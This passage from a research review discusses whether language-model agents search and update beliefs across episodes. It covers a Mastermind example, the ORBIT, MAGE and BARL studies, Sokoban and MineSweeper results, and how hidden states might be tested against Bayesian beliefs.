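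A 14-billion-parameter version matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on these two games. But when comparing model sizes, Lin and colleagues used each model's best checkpoint, judged by third-episode results, so the larger model's figures may be somewhat inflated.

*MAGE* (2026) applies the same idea to games against other players. It also puts past episodes and reflections into the model's input, and reports strong generalization to opponents not used in training.

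### Search in written reasoning

Language models can write out their reasoning before they act, so they can search in the text instead of in their activations. For example, a model might be playing a small version of Mastermind with two positions and three colors. It has guessed red-green and learned that one of these colors is in the right position and the other is not in the code. Four codes remain possible: red-red, red-blue, green-green and blue-green. The model has two guesses left.

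Suppose the model writes down the four codes and considers red-red as its next guess. The feedback would be the same for green-green and blue-green, so the model would win only 75% of the time. It then considers red-blue and chooses it because each of the four codes would give different feedback, which guarantees a win by the last guess.

The model has listed candidates and compared them by a stated criterion. If we count the model and its text as one system, that system meets the 2019 definition of an optimizer, even if the model produces each word by a fixed mapping that does no search. In that case, training has amortized the steps of the search rather than its result. The distinction between amortized inference and internal search still applies, but researchers have to apply it separately to single words and to the whole text.

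However, the text doesn't prove that the model used the list to choose its guess. The model might have stored red-blue as the answer for this situation and added a plausible explanation. Researchers could test this by changing the written list, for example by replacing blue-green with another code, and checking whether the guess changes accordingly. This is much easier than finding and editing a plan in a network's activations.

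Lin and colleagues show a maze agent that writes something like a comparison of its earlier episodes. It recalls that it went up in one and down in another, failed both times, and decides to "explore right instead". They point out that no instruction told it to reflect, though the prompt does tell it to use information from earlier episodes. After failing the first episode, the ORBIT model, which was trained across episodes, visited 4.69 new places on average in the second. The baseline, whose training scored each episode separately, visited 4.11, and the model without extra training visited 1.64. Most of the increase in exploration therefore also appears without training across episodes.

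Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, built the Bayes-adaptive objective into the training of written reasoning about math problems. They describe a phrase such as "Let's reconsider" as a step back up a search tree. Their method, BARL, samples five solutions to a problem and treats each answer, along with the correct one, as a hypothesis. As the model writes, each hypothesis i gets the weight

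wᵢ ∝ p(answer i | text so far) × Πₜ exp(−β |rₜ − rᵢₜ|)

The first factor is the model's own probability for the answer. In the second, rₜ is the reward for step t, and rᵢₜ is what the reward would have been if answer i were correct, so a hypothesis loses weight when it predicts the rewards badly. Training then favors steps with a high weighted average value across the hypotheses. This encourages the model to drop an answer when the evidence is against it and try another.

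The gains were small but consistent. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, BARL averaged 60.3% on four math benchmarks, compared with 58.4% for GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. On two larger models, it led by 1.6 and 0.4 percentage points. It also needed up to 50% fewer tokens (words or parts of words) than GRPO. Zhang and colleagues found little connection between how often a model reflected and how well it did. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reflected more often before this training than after it, yet solved fewer problems, so phrases that look like backtracking are poor evidence of a useful search.

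The Bayesian description also fits less well when a language model solves math problems. A math problem contains everything needed to answer it, so an ideal Bayesian with unlimited computation would know the answer immediately. A language model can still be unsure how a calculation will come out. It also receives no rewards at test time that could rule out a wrong answer, so it has to judge its own progress.

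The same is true of Jiang's Sokoban agent. It can see the whole board, so an ideal player would learn nothing about the level from a failed attempt. Further attempts still helped the agent solve more levels. We can think of its attempts as a slow search in the game itself. The agent tries a sequence of moves, sees where it leads, returns to the start and tries another. Because the level resets, these attempts are closer to what Demski calls selection than a bandit player's pulls are.

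Jiang and colleagues also varied what the agent remembers between attempts. In Sokoban, it solved 34.8% of levels when it kept only the records of earlier attempts and 56.4% when it kept only its reflections. In MineSweeper, it solved 69.5% with only the records, 80.5% with only the reflections, and 74.4% with both. Every fact about the level in a reflection is also in the record, so an ideal Bayesian would never do better with the reflection alone. The model does better because it already partly interpreted the record when it wrote the reflection.

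### What a comparison of hidden states would need

None of these studies of language-model agents compares hidden states with the beliefs of a Bayesian agent. They mostly report what the agents do and write. Zhang and colleagues calculate a posterior partly from the model's own output probabilities and use it as a training signal, so it can't serve as an independent standard.

One obstacle is that a language model has no clearly specified prior. A bandit agent's prior is the distribution of its training tasks, but a language model's expectations also come from a vast amount of text. In a simulated online shop, researchers couldn't list all the possibilities that a belief would have to cover. Small games such as Mastermind are more promising. If every code is equally likely, the correct belief gives equal probability to every code that fits the feedback, and a model could train on many games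 with codes drawn uniformly at random.

A second problem is that a transformer's input contains the full record of the game, so a decoder could work out the belief for itself, as with the untrained bandit networks. This also makes a translation from belief to network state almost certain to fail. A better test would be to change the decoded belief and see whether the next guess changes with it, as Ehrlich's team did with transformers that only predict.

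Written reasoning complicates this test as well. Once the model has written that four codes remain, it can recover that belief from its own text even after researchers edit its activations. The edit might then have no effect, so researchers would have to edit the text too, or edit the activations before the model has written anything.
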